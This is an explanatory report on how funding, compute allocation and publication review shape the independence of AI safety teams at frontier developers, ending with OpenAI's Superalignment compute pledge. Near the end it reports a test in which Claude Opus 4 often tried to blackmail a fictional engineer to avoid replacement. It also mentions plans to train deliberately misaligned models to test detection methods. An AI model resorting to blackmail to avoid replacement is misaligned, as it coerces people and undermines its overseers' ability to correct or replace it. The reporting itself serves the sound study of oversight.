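# How funding and budget control affect the independence and stability of AI safety teams

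## What resources does an AI safety team need, and who decides on them?

An AI safety team works inside an AI developer, mainly to study, test for or reduce the dangers of the developer's own systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI employ people for this work. These companies are frontier developers, meaning that they train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A safety team has no income of its own. Managers who also have products to launch control its salaries, computing power and access to the company's models, and some of the team's findings may be reasons to delay or cancel a launch.

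### Kinds of safety team

Alignment researchers try to get a model to pursue the aims its developers intend, even in situations nobody tested. They use many chips because they train models, alter them and train them again. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) mentions one such experiment from December 2023, in which OpenAI researchers got a weaker model to control a stronger one.

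Evaluation teams test models for dangerous capabilities. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists several concerns, including that a model might find and exploit software vulnerabilities, explain how to obtain biological weapons, or copy itself and acquire resources. To test for these capabilities, a team needs access to the model early enough before public release for the results to affect the launch. Preferably, the team would have a version that does not refuse the test questions.

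Policy enforcement teams (companies tend to call them "safeguards" or "trust and safety") write the rules on permitted use, build the software that scans for violations, and block accounts. Much of their compute goes to ongoing operations and grows with use. The same is true of monitoring the company's own systems. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs as overhead, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). That compute is used to run the monitoring, so researchers can't use it for experiments.

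Ethics and social impact teams study how AI affects people and institutions. Anthropic, for example, told investors that its researchers maintain an index of how people use Claude across the economy and build macroeconomic models of AI's possible effects, in a passage that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such work needs usage data and economists far more than chips.

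These jobs overlap, and one department may do two of them. The distinction still matters for budgets because a cut that severely limits alignment research may barely affect a social impact team.

### Money, posts, compute and access

An AI safety team needs money for salaries, contractors, data and outside tests. It also needs posts, meaning permission to employ people, which managers can withhold even when they could easily afford the salaries. It needs compute, which is the computing power, mostly on specialised chips, used to train, run and study AI models. Finally, it needs access to models and to information such as training records, incident reports and launch dates. Access to models includes unreleased versions, versions without safeguards, and the weights, which are the numbers that determine how a model operates.

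Access costs a company almost nothing in cash, so it is easy to overlook. It may also be getting scarcer, for legitimate security reasons. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, to make theft harder, and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. Someone must then decide which safety researchers can use them.

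A safety team may be unable to get compute in time, even if its company has the money. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of compute, and Mowshowitz expects it to need more. A company with that much cash can afford almost any number of safety researchers, but it may not be able to get more chips by next month. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, in The Indian Express, explains that developers must book much of their capacity years ahead, before they know how much their customers will use. There is also little spare capacity to borrow. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in *AI scaling*, analysts at the research organisation Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the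 fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be growing much faster than supply.

Extra chips for safety mostly have to come from someone who already has them. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents a formal economic model in which a developer splits a committed stock of compute among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and customers. Taking chips from customers reduces the services the company can provide now, while taking them from capability research delays later models. In the model, which loss is smaller depends on how much customers stand to gain once the capability work is finished. In a real company, either choice takes something from a colleague who will probably object. A new position on the safety team can be funded from cash in the bank, so it provokes less conflict.

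### From funders to the team

Control starts with the investors, lenders, customers, donors or parent company whose money the developer needs. These funders determine how much there is to divide. Anthropic's funders have included public shareholders since its stock-market debut on 19 November 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Suppliers can also limit the total. OpenAI relies on rented computing capacity, in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

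The board of directors comes next. It appoints the chief executive and usually approves the annual budget and the largest contracts. Who chooses the directors varies by company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which a trust can generally elect the majority of directors, while a single share controlled by the founders carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally.

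The chief executive decides broadly how to divide resources among customers, capability research and safety. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff. Mathur reports that this earlier group came mainly from the teams that train and run the models, so the transfer took people away from capability work.

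A head of research then divides the research share among teams. The best public description of this step is now old and comes from a half-dozen unnamed people, who told Kahn how OpenAI handled compute in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI had by then publicly pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to its Superalignment team. Leaders reassessed the compute budget every quarter, and between budget meetings researchers could ask for "flex" compute, extra chips for new projects. The vice president of research told the team when a request was refused, but others, including the chief technology officer, took part in the decision. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

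At the end of the chain, the team's leader chooses projects to fit the resources the team receives. Decisions get smaller and more frequent on the way down, and outsiders hear less about them. For example, a chief executive may publish an essay about moving 100 people, while a refused request for chips becomes public only if somebody discloses it. The reporting line, the chain of managers to whom a team answers, usually follows the same route as the money. Internal audit, the unit that checks a company's risk management, can bypass those managers because it reports directly to the board, as Schuett describes, but a safety team under a head of research cannot.

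### Five powers over a budget

A person holds a budget approval right over a team if they can approve, refuse, cut or reassign its money, staff positions or compute. Several people often hold different parts of this power, and it helps to distinguish the parts.

The team can normally only *propose* what resources it should get, in a request written by its leader. To *approve* is to turn all or part of that proposal into a budget. A *veto* is narrower because its holder can block a budget but not write a different one. Investors and lenders sometimes obtain a veto over large spending items by contract. To *reassign* is to move approved resources to another use. To *freeze* is to temporarily stop their use without changing the budget, as in a hiring freeze.

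Reassigning and freezing deserve the most attention because managers can do both after a budget has been promised. A team can be granted its whole budget in January and lose the use of it in March without anyone reopening the January decision. Neither power necessarily harms safety work. Anthropic's transfer of staff in November 2026 moved people towards safety, and OpenAI's pause of some frontier training that August, which Constantin also reports, applied to the training of new models. But a manager who can move 100 people towards safety can ordinarily move them back. A ring-fenced budget removes this power by reserving resources for one purpose, so that management cannot reassign them on its own authority.

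### Independence and stability

Independence is a team's ability to choose questions, reach findings and report them without needing approval from those the findings may hurt. Stability is the continuity of a team's staff, resources and mandate. Whoever controls the budget can damage both, but a team can easily have one without the other.

An AI safety team needs both a secure budget and the freedom to publish, and it can have one without the other. A testing team with a guaranteed five-year budget has job security, but if the product division must clear every report, the public won't learn about failed tests. A small research group that publishes whatever it likes may not exist next quarter if it depends on discretionary spending, which the company can cut at short notice because no contract or law requires it.

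OpenAI's Superalignment team comes fairly close to the second case, since it published its experiment in December 2023 and the company disbanded the team the following May. Publication is weak evidence of independence, though, because managers can approve papers that don't harm their interests. A team can also become less stable without losing any funding or chips. Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, as Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reported, and a departure like that can interrupt a team's work.

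### An invented example

In a fictitious example, a frontier developer has a safety team of 50 people who do alignment research and test for dangerous capabilities. The team asks for 2,000 chips running full time for the coming quarter. The head of research cuts no jobs but approves only 400 chips, and the team's leader decides how to divide them.

| Project | Chips requested | Chips received |
|---|---|---|
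| Train models with deliberately planted flaws and check whether detection methods find them | 800 | 0 |
| Repeat a promising alignment method on the company's largest model | 700 | 0 |
| Test the next model for dangerous capabilities | 300 | 200 |
| Study the inner workings of a small model | 100 | 100 |
| Read transcripts and design new tests | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 | 400 |

The team can no longer test whether its detection methods work, because that requires models with known flaws. Its alignment method works on small models, but the team cannot check whether it still works on the largest one, which matters most. The capability tests continue with fewer attempts. Suppose 300 chips would have allowed 3,000 attempts at a task and 200 chips allow 2,000. If the model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average, the chance that the testers never see it rises from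 about 5% to about 14%.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work. The paper uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By this rough formula, a team of 50 that receives a fifth of the compute it requested would produce 0.2^0.45, or about 48%, of what it would have produced with the full amount. To cause the same loss by cutting staff instead, management would have to reduce the team to about 13 people.

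Greenblatt's formula describes software progress at AI companies, so applying it to safety research is questionable. It also treats extra staff as a smooth substitute for missing chips, which understates the effect of a cut in computing power on this team, because no amount of extra labour can run the large-model experiment on zero chips. For other teams, the formula overstates the effect. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's caution that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. The same cut might barely affect fifty economists in a social impact team.

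### What developers disclose

Counting staff would show no change in the invented team, and real developers have been reluctant to provide even that count. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column from March 2026, reports that the major labs declined to say how many people worked on safety when asked. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, then searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It identified 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or about 3%. The first three companies called the estimates too low but gave no figures of their own. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that the estimate of 119 for its own staff "materially understates" the number. Anthropic may well be right, since a search of public profiles will miss people.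 But Glass.ai also counted temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty schemes, so the 3% could be too low or too high.

Anthropic has gone further on compute. In September 2026 it disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work in a sample week, 13–20 July according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. For research that AI systems carried out, the share was about 12%. Anthropic called these figures conservative because it had counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company plans to publish such measurements regularly, and in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* it promises to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor them. These measurements are better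 than a headcount for catching the kind of cut in the example. But one week shows no trend, and a company-wide share does not show what any one team requested or how much of it managers refused.

The share also depends on how compute is classified. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) want developers to publish their compute allocation as often as every two weeks. They would count all compute with any positive effect on capabilities as capability compute, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic's 6% would probably shrink under that rule. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give, so they would have a third-party auditor verify each disclosure and have the company describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classed as capability work.

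Money is even harder to trace than compute or staff. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. That category is too broad to compare with a compute share or a staff count. Readers also can't convert the 6% into dollars using the $8.95 billion that Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, because that sum also covers running Claude for customers. Epoch AI has broken down the spending of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, into compute for research and development, other compute, staff, and everything else. It could not separate out Anthropic's staff costs, and none of the four categories separates out safety spending.

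## How can a funder influence what a safety team studies and reports?

A funder usually influences a safety team through managers, who decide what the team works on, whom it hires and what it may publish. Medical researchers call the result the funding effect, meaning that research tends to favour its funder's interests. Figures on compute and staff show roughly how much safety research a developer pays for, but not whether the funder affects the findings.

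### Questions, people and dates

The easiest way for a funder to avoid an unwelcome finding is not to fund research that might produce it. American cigarette makers set up a research committee in 1954, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study tobacco and health. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) recounts that by 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine is addictive or that smoking is dangerous. Much of the science was good, and the council did not need anyone to falsify a result.

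A parent company can also change what a team studies by reassigning its researchers. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* relays a Financial Times report from July 2026 that Google DeepMind had reassigned most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors within a year. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, so this was not safety work, and the company may have had good reasons. Still, winning a Nobel Prize did not secure the team's research agenda. Google's money had earlier widened DeepMind's choice of questions by letting its scientists do speculative research with less worry about revenue, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

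An outsider can count the topics a team publishes on over the years and follow job moves on public profiles, but there is no public record of refused proposals.

Hiring and promotion influence a team more slowly. If managers promote the researchers whose work helps products, the team's interests will shift towards products even if no one comments on a paper. Resignations can have the same effect. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most human work) remained. He described "people sort of individually giving up" as the company turned towards products. OpenAI responded that it was proud of its record on safety. Outsiders can observe departures, job advertisements and where people go next, but they can't easily tell whether a researcher left in frustration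 or for a better offer.

Timing matters because a finding that arrives after a launch cannot delay it. Citing people familiar with the matter, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its release. A short test need not be biased, but it gives testers fewer chances to see rare behaviour. Managers can also hold a finished paper until the company has replaced the model it describes, when fewer people will care. The launch date, the dates of the safety report and the paper, and the model version studied give outsiders fairly solid evidence about timing. Some delays are in the public interest, for instance when a developer needs time to fix a flaw that others could exploit.

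### Review and wording

Most companies review research before staff may publish it, and they have legitimate reasons to, since a paper can reveal a trade secret, expose personal data or show attackers how to defeat a safeguard. But a reviewer can use the same procedure to stop a paper that is merely embarrassing, and outsiders cannot tell the difference because in both cases no paper appears. A reviewer can also stop a paper without rejecting it, by requesting more changes until the conference deadline has passed. Outsiders learn about review mostly from leaked policies, former employees, or co-authors at other institutions who know that a draft existed.

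A report's wording is easier to check, because anyone can compare the summary with the tables, as long as editing leaves the tables intact. If a model deceived its testers in 12 of 100 trials, a team could truthfully write in the report's first paragraph that the model deceived testers in 12% of trials, or that it behaved honestly in the large majority of them. Readers would need earlier drafts to see who asked for the gentler wording, but companies rarely release those.

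### Rewards, shares and self-censorship

A company can draw attention away from dangers without intending to. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort between several tasks, some easier to measure than others. In the paper's example of teachers, standardised tests measure basic skills reasonably well but curiosity hardly at all, so opponents of bonuses for test scores expect teachers to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity. They would rather pay teachers a fixed wage, and the model shows when that is better.

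In a simple case, the employer can measure one task and not the other, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for the measured task. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus per hour of measured work is

bonus = B₁ − s × B₂

where B₁ is the value to the employer of one more hour on the measured task, B₂ is the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and s is how much unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra hour of measured work. (When the measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.)

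An AI engineer, for example, might split the week between preparing a launch and looking for dangers in the model. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour of launch work is worth $200 to the company, an hour of looking for dangers is worth $300, and every extra hour on the launch displaces 40 minutes of looking. The best bonus for launch work is then 200 − ⅔ × 300, which is zero, and any larger bonus would make the company worse off by its own reckoning. Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that if a worker finds the two tasks equally tiring and will do some work without a bonus, even a small bonus for the measured task draws all effort to it. If the job is worthless when the other task goes undone, the employer should pay that worker a fixed wage and no bonus.

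Launches are easier to measure than safety work because they have dates, revenue and user numbers. When a team finds and fixes a danger in time, there is no accident to count, and when a test finds nothing, a manager cannot easily tell whether the model is safe or the testers did not look very hard. So it is natural for bonuses, promotions and prestige to go to people who launch products.

Holmstrom and Milgrom advise giving the measurable tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones. That is a decent argument for having a safety team with its own staff on fixed salaries. But the problem remains one level up, because a head of research whom the chief executive judges by launches will be tempted to favor the product group when dividing chips between the two. The advice also works only if the employer values the unmeasured task. If a dangerous model would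 mostly harm strangers, B₂ may be small for the company even when it is enormous for everybody else, and the company's best choice under the formula is then a large bonus for shipping.

Shares in the company are a reward of this kind, and safety researchers often hold them as part of their pay. A researcher who owns $3 million of stock loses $150,000 if their finding delays a launch and lowers the share price by 5%. But shares can also encourage caution. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people who own an asset take better care of it, and a researcher who expects to hold shares for ten years has a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. This incentive applies only to harms that affect the share price before the researcher sells.

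Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign and described the terms to a journalist at Vox. OpenAI then dropped them, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Even if that is true, the threat alone could have kept people quiet. Outsiders can usually learn that staff own shares, but not how much a particular researcher owns, unless that person is a director, a top executive or a very large holder.

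Self-censorship is the hardest channel to observe because it involves no order that could leak. A researcher who expects a refusal drops the question or picks a milder one. Researchers can do this out of loyalty to colleagues as well as fear for their careers. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that people may also come to share a funder's view of which questions are sensible by spending years around the funder. Anonymous surveys could detect some of this. Comparing what researchers publish before and after they leave could also help, but only roughly, since people change employers partly because their interests have changed.

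### The funding effect in medicine

Medicine has the best evidence on how much sponsors affect results, because drug trials are similar enough to compare and most reports declare who paid. Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues (2017) reviewed this evidence in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical research. They collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors, and pooled the results where they could. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

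The review expresses its results as risk ratios. A ratio of 1 means an outcome was equally common in company-sponsored and independent studies, and 1.27 means it was 27% more common in the company-sponsored ones. At that ratio, if 50 of every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

| Outcome, company-sponsored against other studies | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers pooled |
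|---|---|---|---|
| Results on efficacy favour the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

Lundh and colleagues graded the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions and very low for harms. The figure for harms is compatible with a large effect in either direction, so it doesn't show whether sponsorship affects findings on harms. This limits the comparison with AI safety teams, because harms are the closest parallel to what they look for. The fourth row shows that company-sponsored studies more often worded their conclusions in ways that did not match their own results.

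As the last row shows, company-sponsored studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients or doctors from knowing who received which treatment. The review found no difference on several other standard measures of quality, including how researchers assigned patients to treatments and whether they reported outcomes selectively. In a debate among Cochrane's methodologists, Sterne (2013) had argued in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source* that highly skilled and experienced professionals tend to run industry trials, so funding alone is a poor reason to rate a trial lower.

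The review can't show why well-run trials favour the sponsor so often, because nobody assigned sponsors to trials at random. A company may pay to test drugs that it already has good reason to think will work, choose a weak rival drug for the comparison, or leave disappointing trials unpublished. All of these would raise the ratio, though the first involves no distortion. Lundh and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sponsorship by the manufacturer "leads to" more favourable results, which is a stronger causal claim than their comparison can support by itself.

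Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, comes closer to showing that sponsorship causes more favourable results. She compared psychiatric trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different sponsors, so the quality of the drug could not explain the difference. A drug still looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial. In her data, according to ScienceBlog, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, Wyeth, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. Three trials are very few, but Oostrom's overall estimate uses many drug pairs. Differences in dose, trial length, enrolment and patients explained little of the gap. Publication bias, the tendency of disappointing trials to stay unpublished, was an important factor.

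Outsiders could detect selective reporting in medicine because the field keeps records of studies that never reached a journal. The James Lind Library describes how Chan and colleagues followed 274 trial protocols submitted to a Danish ethics committee in the 1990s and compared each plan with what its authors later published. The authors were more likely to report a result in full if it was statistically significant (unlikely to be due to chance alone), and they denied suppressing data despite clear evidence that they had. Other researchers compared published drug trials with the US drug regulator's files. AI safety teams have no ethics committee or regulator that routinely holds a plan for every study, so outsiders can't make the same comparison.

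Adding other funders may weaken the effect, but it doesn't seem to remove it. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 279 of 303 trials funded only by industry (92%) favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 85 of 106 trials (about 80%) that combined industry money with other sources. These are the most cited trials, so they probably include more successes than usual.

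### The tobacco analogy

Abdalla and Abdalla named their project after Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit sympathetic scientists. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies, a group that included OpenAI. Among the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such funding, and 32 had ties to these companies when graduate funding and past employment were also counted. Of the 17 commentaries on AI and society they examined in *Nature* and *Science*, 10 had an author with some financial tie to these companies.

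The numbers show that company funding is widespread, but they do not measure its effect. Abdalla and Abdalla did not check whether funded professors reached more favorable conclusions than unfunded ones, which is the comparison that makes the medical evidence useful. The companies also did not single out ethicists. Among professors working on AI of any sort, 48 of 83 (also 58%) had direct company funding.

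The tobacco analogy has further problems, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla admit. Court cases forced tobacco companies to release documents that revealed their intentions. No comparable record exists for technology companies, so Abdalla and Abdalla say they cannot prove intent and do not claim it. They concede that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is easier to identify than damage from an algorithm. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the gut reaction it provokes, because colleagues could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison may be an effective way to teach that point, but its emotional force is not evidence that the two industries behave alike.

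A safety team depends on its funder more than a professor with tobacco funding does, because the team's whole income comes from the company it studies, while the professor has a university salary and can look for other grants. But cigarette makers publicly denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several AI developers warn loudly about theirs, and a frightening result can make a model sound powerful. A developer's money therefore may not always push findings towards reassurance. The more consistent pressure is probably against findings that would soon hurt the company, for example by delaying a launch or driving away a large customer.

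Google has itself treated a funder's interests as a reason to doubt research critical of the company. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that it questioned work by a group called Campaign for Accountability on the grounds that Oracle, which had an interest in hurting Google, had funded the group.

### Google's ethics researchers

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team, and in 2020 she wrote a paper with colleagues inside and outside the company on the risks of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper had come in too late for proper review and ignored relevant work, including work on reducing the problems it described. Gebru objected to the process and set conditions for staying. She left in December, and she said Google had fired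 her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

The reviewers may have been right that the paper left out relevant literature, and academic referees often make the same complaint. But referees don't usually work for the company whose technology the paper criticises, and they can't end an author's employment. The paper still came out at a conference the following March, perhaps because some of its authors had never worked for Google.

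Less than three weeks after Gebru's exit, Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) revealed that Google had introduced a review for "sensitive topics", citing internal communications and interviews. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or politics. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Gizmodo's *Google Reportedly Told AI Scientists To 'Strike A Positive Tone' In Research* discussed this wider change alongside the Gebru dispute.

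Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) gives the list of topics. It includes China, Iran, religion and COVID-19, which would make many companies nervous. It also includes systems that recommend content and bias in Google's own services, both of which are close to the core of its business. Shortly before a study on recommendation systems was published, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The authors then removed all references to Google products.

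After that edit, a reader could still learn that recommendation systems have certain problems, but not that Google's had them.

Google declined to comment on the report. Two months later it also dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-lead, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. Executives then told staff they wanted to regain trust, according to ARY News' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. They promised a questionnaire to assess each project's risks and help scientists through the reviews, and said most papers would not need extra vetting. The change might make the process more predictable, but the company would still be reviewing research about itself.

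### Publication limits at DeepMind and OpenAI

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported on new limits on publishing research at Google DeepMind, in a story that also ran in Ars Technica as *DeepMind is holding back release of AI research* (2025). Seven current and former research scientists said tougher vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. Three former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release papers that rivals could exploit or that made Gemini look bad beside other models. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) adds that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and that researchers often had to convince several staff members before they could publish.

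DeepMind replied that it had always been committed to advancing AI research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. Commercial secrecy explains much of what the newspaper reported, even if DeepMind had no wish to hide dangers. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most chatbots, in 2017, and competitors built their businesses on it. One current researcher told the newspaper they could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now.

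Secrecy explains DeepMind's reported treatment of weak results less well, since a rival gains little from learning that Gemini lost a comparison. But researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. A company that only wanted to look good would have published that work. DeepMind seems more likely to have wanted to avoid trouble in general, which would lead it to hold back safety findings too.

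Researchers who dislike such rules can leave, which puts some limit on how strict a company can be. Fortune (2026) cites figures from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, showing that 25% of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive, but their evidence is weak because the departures and the rules only coincided in time. DeepMind did not respond to a request for comment on the figures.

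OpenAI's dispute was about the effect of AI on jobs. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cited four anonymous people who said that the company had become more guarded about publishing research on possible economic harm, and that this had contributed to at least two departures from the economic research team. One was Tom Cunningham, an economist who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between rigorous research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for OpenAI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* reports that he went to METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

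OpenAI denied that it had narrowed the work. It told WIRED that it had hired a chief economist and expanded the team's scope to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. According to a summary of WIRED's report, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company in an internal memo to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI also describes a programme that brings university economists onto the team part-time to lead their own work.

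Both accounts could be accurate. A team can study more subjects, with more people, and still find it harder to publish gloomy results. Kwon's position is reasonable for an executive who thinks a company should offer solutions along with problems, but it makes publication depend on having something constructive to add, and some problems have no known remedy. Miles Brundage had left OpenAI a year earlier, after leading the team the economists once belonged to. He wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company, and that he had helped write OpenAI's, but that they had become too much for him. His account is more convincing because he concedes most of the company's case.

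### When developers publish against themselves

AI companies publish a good deal of bad news about themselves and their technology, so they are not simply suppressing it. Landymore notes in *Closed Book* that OpenAI has long published research on the possible safety and economic effects of its own technology. In 2023, its researchers and an outside co-author estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the work tasks of about 80% of American workers. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its new model, Claude Opus 4, often tried to blackmail a fictional engineer in a test where it was about to be replaced by another model, including in 84% of runs in one version of the test. The 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported for safety work was not obviously flattering either.

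These examples are strong evidence against the crudest version of the funding effect, in which managers read every paper and block whatever embarrasses the company. They are much weaker evidence against selective publication, because a sponsor's results can include some unfavorable ones and still be lopsided. In Wyeth's 14 trials of Effexor, for example, the drug failed to beat Prozac in two but beat it in the other 12.

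Suppose a safety team completes 20 studies, ten favourable to the company and ten unfavourable. It publishes all the favourable studies and five of the unfavourable ones. The company can point to those five as proof of its candour, but two-thirds of the published studies are favourable, compared with half of all the studies completed. The ratio of those two shares is 1.33, in the same range as the ratios that Lundh and colleagues found in medicine.

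It also matters which five appear. Anthropic published the blackmail result when it released the model, so the finding did not stop the launch, and many readers took it as a sign of honesty. Admitting a flaw does a company fairly little harm if it has already fixed the flaw or if competitors' models share it. Findings are more damaging when they give the company a reason not to go ahead with an upcoming release, or indicate that a safeguard customers rely on does not work. If the company publishes these as often as the less damaging ones, the case that it publishes selectively is weak. To find out, an outsider would need to know which studies the team began, what it told managers before each launch and which drafts went unpublished.

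## What happened to the compute promised to OpenAI's Superalignment team?

If managers refuse the compute for an experiment, it can't run, and there is no paper for a reviewer to hold back. The best-known dispute over such refusals took place at OpenAI between July 2023 and May 2024. It began with the company's public promise of compute for its Superalignment team.

### The pledge and the plan

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, head of alignment, would lead it. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) opened by saying that the company was starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said the 20% would be used "over the next four years" for "solving the problem of superintelligence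 alignment".

The announcement also advertised jobs, and the compute must have made them more attractive. Leike posted that 20% was "not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one, so the older team's future now depended on the new project.

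The team's plan needed a lot of compute. Developers were aligning their models largely by having people rate the answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models became too clever for people to supervise. The team wanted to build an AI system about as good as a human alignment researcher, check that it was trustworthy, and use it to work out how to align smarter systems. It would also train misaligned models on purpose to see whether its tests could detect them. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an interview with Filan (2023), Leike said the approach was appealing because OpenAI could add more AI researchers just by buying more chips.

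Leike wanted to know by mid-2025 which techniques would work, to have the automated researcher mostly finished by mid-2026, and to solve the whole problem by mid-2027. He said the team would have to tell the public if it failed.

### Requests and refusals

The fullest account of the team's compute comes from Kahn's half-dozen unnamed sources, who all said the team never got close to 20% of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023. By their account, its share of the quarterly budget was far smaller, and the company's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. The two executives the sources linked to the refusals, Bob McGrew and Mira Murati, did not respond to Kahn.

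One of these people said that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

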